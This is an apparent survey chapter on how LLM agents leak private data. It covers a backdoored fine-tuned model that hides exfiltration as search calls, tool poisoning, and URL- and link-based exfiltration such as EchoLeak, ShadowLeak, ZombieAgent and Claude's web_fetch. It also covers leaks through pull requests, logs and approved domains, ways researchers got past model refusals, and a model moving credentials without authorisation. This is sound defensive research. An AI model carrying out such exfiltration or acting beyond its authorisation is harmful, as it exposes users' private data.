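A model can also leak data with no malicious text in its context, if someone has trained it to. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) demonstrated this with an attack called Back-Reveal. In the scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant, such as one for people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. Users download it and connect it to their own tools, including web search and a store of what it remembers about them.

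The model behaves normally until a question contains certain words common in its field, such as the name of a dementia drug. It then calls the memory tool, encodes what it finds there, and puts the result in a request that looks like a search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a source of documentation, and the user still gets a useful answer.

Zhang and Pei trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested each on three subjects, using invented user data. When a question contained the trigger words, the model called the memory tool and then contacted the attacker's server more than 94% of the time in every configuration. On 5,000 general questions, it did so between 0.1% and 1.2% of the time, depending on the model and the number of trigger words. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by 0.9%. Someone who tested the model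 on general questions before adopting it would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

These percentages measure how well the attacker's training worked, so they cannot be compared with those for tool poisoning, which measure how easily a stranger's text can mislead a model. Teaching models to resist injected instructions does not help here, because the context contains none. The danger is greatest for people who run downloaded models with unrestricted web access. A company that uses a vendor's hosted model and allows it to contact only a few approved services is much less exposed.

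The attacker's server can also return text that steers the conversation towards details the attacker does not have yet. Extrapolating from the single-turn results, Zhang and Pei estimate an upper bound of about 7.8 of the ten items in a user's profile collected over five turns. This assumes that the user always cooperates and the trigger persists. If the chance that both conditions hold is one half at each turn, the estimate drops to 2.6 items.

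### Injection tests of newer models

Most of the models in MCPTox date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, and these results have improved a great deal.

In late 2025, resistance to prompt injection still depended heavily on how many times an attacker could try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Against Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for competing models were as high as 92%. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded over 99% of the time. The 63% rate suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others, which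 an average for single attempts doesn't show.

The setting also made a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

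Later Claude models did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation in the card. But resistance to injected commands does not imply caution about harmful requests in general, since Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared in tests without its production safeguards.

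OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 family, released in June 2026, are also in the low single digits. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct injection succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the flagship model, and indirect injection 3.77% of the time. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with another model trained for the purpose. These percentages are success rates for attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a real deployment will leak.

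Such results may not carry over to poisoned tools. Wang and colleagues took malicious commands from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in a tool's output, and put them in tool descriptions instead. With Qwen3-8b, these commands succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, whereas the descriptions written for MCPTox succeeded 14.0% of the time without reasoning and 41.8% with it. By their account, a tool's output is the most recent text in the context, while a description is one of many and must give the model an occasion to act on it. An attack that fails in one place may therefore work in another after rewriting, so a model's resistance in one place is weak evidence of its resistance elsewhere.

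In *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), malicious instructions in the user's prompt failed in all 15 runs on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, but tool-poisoning and data-exfiltration attacks succeeded in all 15. In Cursor, all three attacks succeeded every time. Fifteen successes out of 15 are good evidence that a particular attack is reliable, although a different poisoned tool might succeed less often.

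One reason for the gap may be that models learn to recognise what attacks usually look like. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with a conventional attention-getting marker in front of the malicious instruction. The average attack success rate across all models rose by 2.0 percentage points, but for parameter tampering on Claude 3.7 Sonnet it fell from 47.7% to 6.4%, so the marker seems to have alerted that model to the attack. ContextLeak's descriptions read like ordinary documentation and contain no explicit command, which may be why existing detectors missed nearly all of them.

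### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often easier to attack because they are better at following instructions, including malicious ones. Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about recent models' skill with tools. If this is generally true, poisoned tools will become more dangerous as models become more capable.

The best evidence for the claim comes from Qwen3, because Wang and colleagues could switch its reasoning on and off without changing the model. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

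| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning increased the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. The researchers excluded invalid outputs from their calculation, so malformed answers cannot explain the difference. But the table does not support their claim about size, because the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

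ContextLeak's results are mixed in the same way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, selected the malicious tool for only 43% of users when the target was the user's prompt. But it also chose the right tool in just 18% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% for Qwen-3.5-9B, and a model that can barely use tools is less useful to an attacker. The pattern disappears among competent models, since GPT-5-mini selected the malicious tool more often than the larger GPT-5.1 for the same target.

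Newer evidence counts against a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, was also the most resistant. Their result is more relevant here than the system cards because it concerns tool poisoning itself, but the cards point the same way. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 as more robust than Sonnet 4.6, so ContextLeak's 22% in Claude Code may be too high for the newer model.

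Stronger models don't always resist attacks better. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the flagship Sol than against the cheaper Terra (3.32%) and the faster Luna (2.94%), though these differences are small compared with those between developers. A clearer example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model that did badly in Xie and colleagues' tests.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. An attacker can exploit a model only if it has some skill with tools, and reasoning seems to make a model that hasn't been trained against injection follow whatever the descriptions contain more thoroughly. Once a model has enough skill to be exploited, training against injection appears to matter more than capability, and the developers of some of the strongest models have invested heavily in it. This would explain why the correlation was visible in 2025, when few models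 had much protection, and why it had broken down by the middle of 2026. A capable model from a developer who neglects this training could therefore be among the easiest to exploit.

Training against injection does nothing about data that an agent moves on its own initiative. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that Sol took actions users had not authorised more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and sometimes moved credentials without permission. NeuralTrust, a security company, considers this the card's most important security finding. OpenAI attributes the change to the model's greater persistence. Each extra copy of a credential is one more that a later tool call could expose, even if the agent has not sent it to an outsider. The link between capability and risk may be harder to break here, because agents also need persistence to finish long tasks.

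## Private data carried in web addresses

If an agent can open web pages, an attacker can extract private data without a malicious tool, because the page address is a tool-call argument and the model can write the data into it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger, mentions dozens of such flaws in AI products since he first reported one in early 2023. Vendors have introduced a series of rules about which addresses an agent may open, but researchers have found a gap in most of them.

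### What a web request sends

In the invented address `https://example.com/recipes/soup?servings=4`, `example.com` identifies the server to contact. The browser sends that server the path, `/recipes/soup`, and the query, `servings=4`. Encryption hides both from anyone in between, but the server must read them to return the right content. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so whoever runs the server can look up any data in them later. Even if the server returns an error, it has already received the data.

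An agent restricted to reading web pages can still leak data through the addresses it requests. *The Read-Only Lie*, on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, argues that the path of a GET request, the type used to fetch a page, carries information outward. A tool limited to GET seems safe because GET requests, unlike the POST requests used to submit data, are not supposed to change anything. Some services that scan links for malware publish the addresses they scan, which can include private ones, so people other than the attacker may also see the data.

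### Who makes the request

The model only writes the address. Another program makes the request, and where that program runs determines who could notice or block it.

| Who makes the request | What triggers it | Who could see it leave |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | An image in the agent's answer | The user's company, if it monitors its devices or network |
| A chat app's servers | A link in the agent's message | The chat app's operator |
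| The AI provider's servers | The agent calls its fetch tool | The AI provider |

Many chat interfaces accept answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. When an answer includes an image, the browser requests it from its web address as soon as the answer appears. If the address contains private data, this request leaks the data without a final tool call.

Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram also fetch ordinary links, to build previews that show the linked page's title and perhaps a picture. If an agent posts a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, the preview request sends the data immediately, without the user having to click on it. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw was exposed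 in its default Telegram configuration, and that one line in its settings file turns the previews off.

Slack similarly lets developers turn off previews of the links and media in their app's messages, according to advice from Rehberger that Willison (2024) relayed. Either setting helps only if the person who connects the agent knows about it. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer preview settings for individual chats, so that an organisation could have channels that are safe for agents.

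When the agent calls its own fetch tool, the request usually comes from the provider's servers. Many coding agents instead run on the developer's computer, where the user may be able to approve each request. *Takedown* (2025), a study of security flaws in coding agents, found that one product did not ask for approval before using its built-in fetch tool. By default, that product's context included workspace information and the contents of open files, so an injected instruction could make the agent send them out without having to read anything else.

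### From Bing Chat to EchoLeak

When Rehberger reported the image problem to Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023, neither Bing Chat nor ChatGPT had an effective rule against it. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy, a header that tells the browser which sites a page can load content from. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme yet, and Rehberger found little interest there in fixing the problem.

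In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` to decide whether ChatGPT could display an image, but did not explain how it worked. Rehberger figured out parts of it from the outside, found ways around it, and found that the macOS and iOS apps did not have it. He reported another bypass in October 2024. By then, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, an attacker could obtain past chats as well as future ones.

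Microsoft's list of permitted sites had a different weakness. In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Ravia (2025) named it EchoLeak in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open or click on anything from the attacker.

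An attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email as relevant material and follow the instructions in it. Its answer then contains an image whose address includes private data. The browser would refuse to load an image from the attacker's site, so the address points to Microsoft Teams, which the browser allows. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that the Teams address redirects the request, including the private data, to the attacker's server.

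The browser contacted only a permitted site, so the rule worked as written, but it did not cover what that site would do with the request. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time it was published.

### ShadowLeak and the agent's own browser

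EchoLeak still needed the user's browser to load an image. Later in 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that an agent could leak data without a browser. They targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour before it writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to research the day's emails. One email comes from an attacker and contains instructions in text too small or too pale to see. The agent finds an employee's name and home address in another email, adds them to a web address and opens it, with none of this shown on the screen.

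OpenAI's `url_safe` check limited the images that the ChatGPT interface could load, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent's browsing tool could open. The agent had other protections. It refused the researchers' first, direct requests, sometimes failed to open suspicious addresses, and would not put personal details into an address in readable form. The researchers got past these protections by presenting the request as a routine personnel matter and having the model encode the details first. By their account, the layer that opened the page then received only a harmless-looking string.

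Radware reports that its final version worked every time in repeated tests, while a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of one of the elaborate emails and gives its success rate as 50%. Neither company says how many attempts it made. OpenAI's lower figure suggests that 100% is too high as a general estimate, though the difference matters little to an attacker who can send a second email.

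The move to OpenAI's servers also made the leak harder for companies to detect. A company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its laptops can record an employee's permitted use of ChatGPT, but not the request to the attacker. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes Radware as saying it knew of no real attacks. However, victims would have had almost no way to notice one.

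Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. When the researchers tested ChatGPT again, it opened addresses only in the exact form it had received them and would not add anything to them, even when explicitly told to.

### ZombieAgent and ready-made addresses

The new rule stopped the model from writing private data into an address, but the model could still choose which address to open. In the attack described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the researchers sent an email listing a prepared address for every letter and digit. The agent opened the addresses that spelled out the private text, one character at a time. No address contained anything private, but the attacker could reconstruct the text from the requests.

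The news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* attributes the flaw to OpenAI's failure to stop ChatGPT from adding a single letter to a web address. Radware says ChatGPT added nothing. If so, a stricter ban on changing addresses would not have stopped the attack.

Radware also examined two rules meant to protect ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts it keeps between conversations. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's address that came from memory. But it could read memory first and then use Gmail. A malicious file could therefore save an instruction in memory for ChatGPT to read a particular email whenever the user sent a message, and that email would supply the addresses. A single shared file could then cause leaks in all the user's later chats.

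Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it.

### OpenAI's public-address check

OpenAI explained the general version of this rule on 28 January 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address automatically, ChatGPT checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If so, the agent can load the page or image. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may contain information from the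 conversation. Rehberger believes an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

The check relies on the crawler having found an address without seeing the conversation, which makes the address very unlikely to contain anything from that conversation. The check doesn't depend on the site's reputation or the model's assessment of the request, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to classify a new address as harmless.

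OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and gives two reasons against relying on one. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address on a trusted site can lead to the attacker's site. EchoLeak used this route. Redirects are less dangerous under the new check, because a site that receives only a public address has no private data to pass on. Second, people visit far more sites than any list could hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users would learn to click through them.

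That second objection also applies to OpenAI's own check. A page published this morning, a private document or a search page with the user's terms in its address may be missing from the index. The post gives no figure for how often users see the warning, so it is hard to judge whether they will keep reading it. Still, the warning shows the address and states the specific risk, which gives the user more information than a general alert about an unfamiliar site.

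OpenAI's safeguard is meant only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, and a user who approves the warning can still send the data. By March, OpenAI was calling the mechanism Safe Url and describing it as a second line of defence for the rare cases in which training fails to make the model refuse. It also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. This wider coverage addresses what Embrace The Red considers the final practical risk, that some of OpenAI's developers will not know about the check and will build features without it. The mobile apps were an earlier example of this problem.

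#### The leak that remains

An agent can still leak information through which public pages it opens. Rehberger described using one address per character in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's technical paper on the check acknowledges that this still works. The attack now requires the crawler to have already recorded the pages. That rules out addresses made up for a single email, but the owner of a large blog probably has enough indexed pages already.

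Rehberger proposes two ways to make this harder. ChatGPT could cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit would use the stored copy and send nothing to the site. Or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Suppose an attacker has one page per letter and the agent tries to spell "Hannah" by visiting them. The server would receive requests only for H, A and N, so the attacker would learn which letters the name contains but not the full name.

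Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already does either of these things, and he accepts that some data would still get out. A ban on repeat visits also works only if the attacker reuses addresses. It would not have stopped ZombieAgent, for which Radware prepared separate addresses for each position in the text to keep the characters in order. Requiring every page to be in the index already is a greater obstacle to that version, because the attacker would need many more indexed pages.

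Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT resists these attacks better than the model alone does. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tested whether instructions in outside content could make models reveal a secret. An OpenAI model accessed through the API leaked it in up to 100% of trials, depending on the condition, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they do not attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. Still, the gap is large enough to show that results for a bare model can greatly overstate the risk in a product built on it. Results for ChatGPT can also understate the risk in an agent that a developer builds on the same model, because the agent does not automatically get ChatGPT's protections.

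### Claude's memory, one link at a time

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a rule for `web_fetch`, Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude, that did not need an index. The tool could open an exact address only if the user had entered it or Claude's search tool had returned it. Code outside the model enforced the rule, so the tool would not open an address containing the user's answers even if a malicious page convinced Claude to add them and try. The design had impressed Willison.

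The researcher Ayush Paul found that the rule had one more exception, for links on pages Claude had already fetched. This exception is useful for ordinary browsing, but it lets the owner of a page decide which addresses are permitted. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by navigating an alphabetical directory. Each page had links for the next letter, and Claude followed the ones that spelled out what it remembered about the user. This gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer.

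The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the link would have been less likely to notice anything suspicious. This limits the value of reviewing a site by hand before letting an agent visit it.

Paul published the attack on 9 July 2026, about six months after Radware's account of ZombieAgent. Both attacks encoded a message in the choice between permitted links, and neither rule covered links that an attacker supplied. OpenAI's check would probably have blocked Paul's version, because his site generated its nested links as Claude browsed and a crawler was unlikely to have recorded them all.

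Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. It then removed the tool's ability to follow links from the pages it fetches. The fix is simple and does not depend on the model's judgement, but if a page refers to a second document, Claude has to find that document through search or get its address from the user.

### Search queries

A search tool presents a related problem because the model writes the query. A vendor cannot limit the agent to queries that are already public, since most useful queries combine words in a new way and often include details from the user's request. For example, an agent has to name a rare illness to look up its treatment.

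When an agent uses an ordinary search engine, its query goes to the search company, not to whoever wrote the injected instruction. The user may not want the company to have that data, but the attacker can't steal it without some way to see the query, such as running the search service. The models that Zhang and Pei trained to leak data sent disguised searches to the attacker's own server among normal retrieval calls, so that someone reading the log would see an agent gathering sources. OpenAI applies Safe Url to searches in Deep Research, which shows that it also considers queries a possible route for leaks.

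The largest published experiment on this subject is *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). It concerns web addresses more than search queries, because its "web search" tool retrieves the text of a given address. The agent had this tool and a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional project. The user asked for a summary of a blog post, and invisible text in the post told the agent to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server. The attack succeeded only if the agent used both the knowledge base and the web tool correctly.

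The researchers tried 89 injection templates in 12 versions each, which makes 1,068 attempts per model, on 28 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |

Six models had an attack success rate of 0.0%. Rall and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability, but models from the same company tended to have similar rates. They credit OpenAI's good results to training models to prioritize higher-level instructions over text from tools. This fits the later evidence that a developer's effort matters more than a model's capability. Amazon's small Nova Micro also had a rate of 0.0%, but a zero does not always mean resistance, because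 the success rate alone cannot distinguish a refusal from a mistake.

Disguising the instructions usually made the attack less effective. The unmodified templates had the highest success rate, just over 12% across all models, and heavily altered versions often failed because the models could not follow them. Several of the most successful templates had been public since 2023. The agent's only protection was the model's own training, so an address check like the one OpenAI now uses could have blocked the final request in every case. Most of the models are also old now, so the figures are more useful for comparing developers' efforts in 2025 than for estimating current risk.

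### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026

Microsoft still relied on limiting which sites the browser could contact, but researchers kept finding permitted services that would forward a request. The security company Varonis disclosed a chain of flaws called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot treated as an instruction to search the victim's email. A timing flaw then let the browser load an image from the answer before Copilot's code had made the answer safe.

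The browser could not contact the attacker's server, but it could contact Bing, which has a feature that fetches an image from a given address and searches for similar ones. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the browser sent Bing a permitted request, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the title of a private email. This is server-side request forgery, an old type of flaw in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Varonis followed this attack in August with CoSnitch, another way to make Copilot leak data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, and that Microsoft has patched it.

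On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each begins with an email that the victim never opens, and takes effect when the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the details:

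| How the data left | Identifier | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot put it in an image address, which Bing fetched | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Copilot saved a document with the data in a link, which Microsoft's background processing later opened | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Copilot ran code that got around the network limits of its sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

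Microsoft's filters against injected instructions did not stop any of the three. Cato knows of no customers whose data was stolen. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so users do not have to install anything. Microsoft rated the third flaw critical. A rule about images or links would have been least likely to prevent this one, because the code contacted the attacker's server directly.

The first attack made Bing fetch an image, as SearchLeak had done earlier in the year. The repetition suggests that fixing individual routes to Bing is less reliable than preventing Bing from fetching addresses that Copilot has written. It does not prove that Microsoft's earlier repair was faulty, because different flaws can lead to the same service. In the document attack, a file-processing service makes the request some time after Copilot has answered, so a check on the pages that Copilot itself opens would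 miss it.

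## Logs, messages and other approved destinations

Users install many agents to send email, post messages, propose code changes or keep logs, so these agents have to write to places that other people can read. If an attacker can read one of those places, the agent can leak private data by writing it there. Restricting the agent to a list of approved destinations does not stop the leak, because the list has to include the places the agent needs for its work.

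### Chat history sent through WhatsApp

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent in Cursor connected to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one that offered a fact of the day. The malicious tool had a harmless description when the user approved it and a different one the second time the server started. The new description changed how the agent used the trusted server's sending tool. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and included the chat history that was in its context. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, but this didn't protect the chat history because the attacker was the recipient.

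Encryption did not protect the data, because the attacker was the recipient. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, since the server never handled the data or received a call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list may not recognise. The stolen text was out of sight to the right of a short greeting.

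On 9 April 2025, Invariant Labs added a test with no malicious server. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number and sent the instructions as a WhatsApp message. The agent read them when it listed recent chats, then leaked the victim's contacts. The researchers found this harder than the original attack and had to reword the instructions. They suggest that models may give tool output less authority than tool descriptions. They do not report how many attempts they made in either test.

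### Private repositories in a public pull request

Willison cites GitHub's MCP server as a single server that provides the whole lethal trifecta. His example is based on a demonstration in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025). A user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent followed instructions in an issue filed by an attacker, read the user's private repositories, and wrote what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public code. The pull request revealed a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

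The attacker needed no server or inbox to receive the data, because anyone could read the pull request. Claude Desktop users must confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many permanently allow a tool and then stop watching.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone, because the server's code had no flaw. Invariant proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it also blocks tasks that involve two repositories. The published example covers only GitHub's tools.

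In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial defence. Its remote server now scans the inputs of all tool calls that concern public repositories and blocks any call that contains a secret, such as an access key, unless the user overrides the block. GitHub acknowledges that the scan does not stop leaks of other data. A salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format, so the scan would probably have let both through.

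### A logging call after the real task

Logging is a convenient pretext for theft because many organisations require a record of what their software does. Trail of Bits showed in 2025 that a tool description could make an agent forward a conversation. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make an unauthorised logging call and how accurately they fill in its arguments.

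In one scenario, the user has enabled an attacker's MCP server alongside the servers needed for work. One of the attacker's tools is a logger, and the description of another contains an instruction to use it. The agent carries out the user's task, calls the logger, and then answers. The call to the logger contains the user's query, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response, and the answer the agent is about to give.

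Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests on five real servers: GitHub, Mapbox for maps, PayPal, Playwright for browser automation and YFinance for market data. They used five versions of the malicious description and averaged the results. An attack succeeded if the logging call came immediately before the agent's answer. A separate score covers only the successful attacks:

logging accuracy = correct fields ÷ (4 × successful logging calls)

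The query and the server name had to match the originals exactly. The two responses counted as correct if the similarity of their wording to the originals was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A paraphrase could therefore count as a miss and still reveal the content.

| Model | Attack success | Logging accuracy | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63–86% | 82–95% | −0.3 to +1.0 |
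| GPT-OSS-120B | 85–95% | 80–94% | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96–100% | 77–86% | −1.8 to +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 94–96% | −21.5 to −2.4 |

Each range covers a model's results on all five servers, except GPT-5's, which excludes Playwright and YFinance. GPT-5 produced no valid tool calls with those two servers even without an attack, so the attack's zero success rate there is not evidence of resistance.

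In most combinations, agents completed the user's task about as often under attack as without it. The exception was GPT-5, whose completion rate fell from 72.1% to 50.6% on GitHub and from 51.0% to 32.6% on Mapbox, so some users would have noticed a problem. The small changes on Playwright and YFinance are weak evidence of stealth, because the agents completed less than a quarter of those tasks even without an attack. The attack also tended to increase token use. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's usage on YFinance rose from about 51,000 to 95,000 tokens.

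Hu and colleagues also tested simpler requests for the logging call. Claude Sonnet 4 complied at least 98.9% of the time on every server, but GPT-4o's compliance depended more on how the request was worded. On the GitHub server, descriptions that only directed GPT-4o to the logger succeeded in at most 12.4% of runs, while the best description that presented logging as a mandatory step with an official reason succeeded in 66.8%.

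These models are now old. The researchers also saw the behaviour in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4.5, but they tried only one configuration of each and did not measure how often it occurred.

Filters that read tool descriptions did badly. DataSentinel, a detector of prompt injection, passed all 100 malicious descriptions. Another detector caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, since an honest description also tells the model when and how to use a tool. Hu and colleagues then tested three defences with GPT-4o on the GitHub tasks:

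| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6% |
| IPIGuard, which checks tool calls against a graph of their dependencies | 60.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which places reminders of the real task around other text | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o as a reviewer of tool descriptions | 55.4% |

All three also reduced the share of tasks completed, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the host should authorise the action itself, regardless of the description. It could request separate approval when a call is unnecessary for the user's task or passes one server's data to another. They did not test this control.

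### Leaks that begin when somebody opens the record

A log can leak data even if the attacker has no access to it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a test application that helps a bank check a customer's identity. The application gave an OpenAI model the customer's personal details and material from the web, some of which contained an injection. The model produced an image with the customer's data in its address, as in the earlier attacks on chat interfaces. A second model that checked the answers blocked this answer, so the user's browser never requested the image.

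The application blocked the answer and flagged the conversation, but the answer still went into OpenAI's log of the conversation. A developer investigating the alert would probably open that log first. OpenAI's viewer displayed the answer as Markdown, including the image, so the developer's browser requested the image and sent the data to the attacker.

Other defences in the application leave the same gap. For example, if the application removes images from answers, the user may see an odd or empty reply and click "thumbs down", which can send the conversation to a developer for review. PromptArmor also found that the preview screens where developers test new agents displayed images unsafely.

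PromptArmor reported the problem on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, supplied steps to reproduce it three days later, and answered questions on 24, 25 and 26 November. The report was closed as "not applicable" on 4 December. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI said that Bugcrowd had handled the report and that OpenAI had not seen it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, with a fix under way. PromptArmor's timeline ends there and does not record a completed fix.

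Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar weakness in email. Willison noted in May 2026 that it could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could include images from outside sites, so opening a message could send data to an attacker. The data could include OneDrive links that let anyone who has them download the linked files.

### Attackers with accounts on approved domains

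Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access. In 2025, the default setting let this code contact only a short list of sites, described as package managers, which supply software. Rehberger noticed that the list also included `api.anthropic.com`, where developers use Anthropic's services, including file storage.

Every customer of the file service uses the same web address. An API key, a secret code in the request, determines whose account receives the file. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which a malicious document supplies the attacker's key. Claude saves the user's last conversation to a file and uploads it to the attacker's account. The network check allows the upload because the domain is on the approved list. One upload could contain up to 30 MB, far more than an attacker could practically fit in a web address.

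The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt. Claude then kept refusing, partly because a key in plain text looked suspicious, until he found a version it accepted. He reported the problem on 25 October 2025 and was told within an hour that it was a model safety issue and out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

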